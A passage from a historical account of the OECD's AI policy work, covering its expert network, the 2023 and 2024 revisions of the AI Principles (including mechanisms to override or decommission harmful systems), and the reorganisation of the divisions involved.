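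The reason for Carblanc's departure is unknown, as is whether Plonk took over immediately. Her only known later role is a seat on the board of the Datasphere Initiative.

### The AI Principles and the division after Carblanc

In July 2019 CDEP decided to make its use of outside experts permanent. According to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), it set up a network of AI experts, which first met in early 2020, because the expert group had worked well. The acronym AIGO now refers to a different body, a working party of government delegates on AI governance, which the network advises.

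The Council has revised the Recommendation twice. On 8 November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system. The 2019 definition covered systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The new one covers both explicit and implicit objectives and adds "content" to the list of outputs, which brings in systems that generate text and images.

The Council went further in its revision of 3 May 2024, adding passages on disinformation, the environment and responsible business conduct. The revision followed a review of how governments had used the principles, in which the OECD (2024) also reported governments' views on the main opportunities and risks of advanced AI. The Council also called for mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour. This is close to Rotenberg's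 second demand of five and a half years earlier, although he had asked for a duty to shut a system down, not just the means to do so. The principles still do not include the ban on scoring.

The division that Carblanc had run grew and then broke up. By 2020 the working party on security and privacy had become two, according to the OECD (2020) outlook on the digital economy. When the next digital ministerial meeting took place in December 2022, Perset ran an AI unit still within the Digital Economy Policy Division, according to the OECD's *Digital Ministerial*. Plonk became a deputy director of the directorate after 2023, and CDEP became the Digital Policy Committee in 2024. AI and emerging digital technologies now have their own division, and another division handles data and privacy. The AI Standards Hub names Perset as acting head of the AI division.

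As of 2026, the May 2024 text is still the current version of the AI Principles. Other institutions have begun to examine the OECD's work on AI. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026) contains a draft resolution on how the OECD assesses the effects of AI on the future of work, written for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states.
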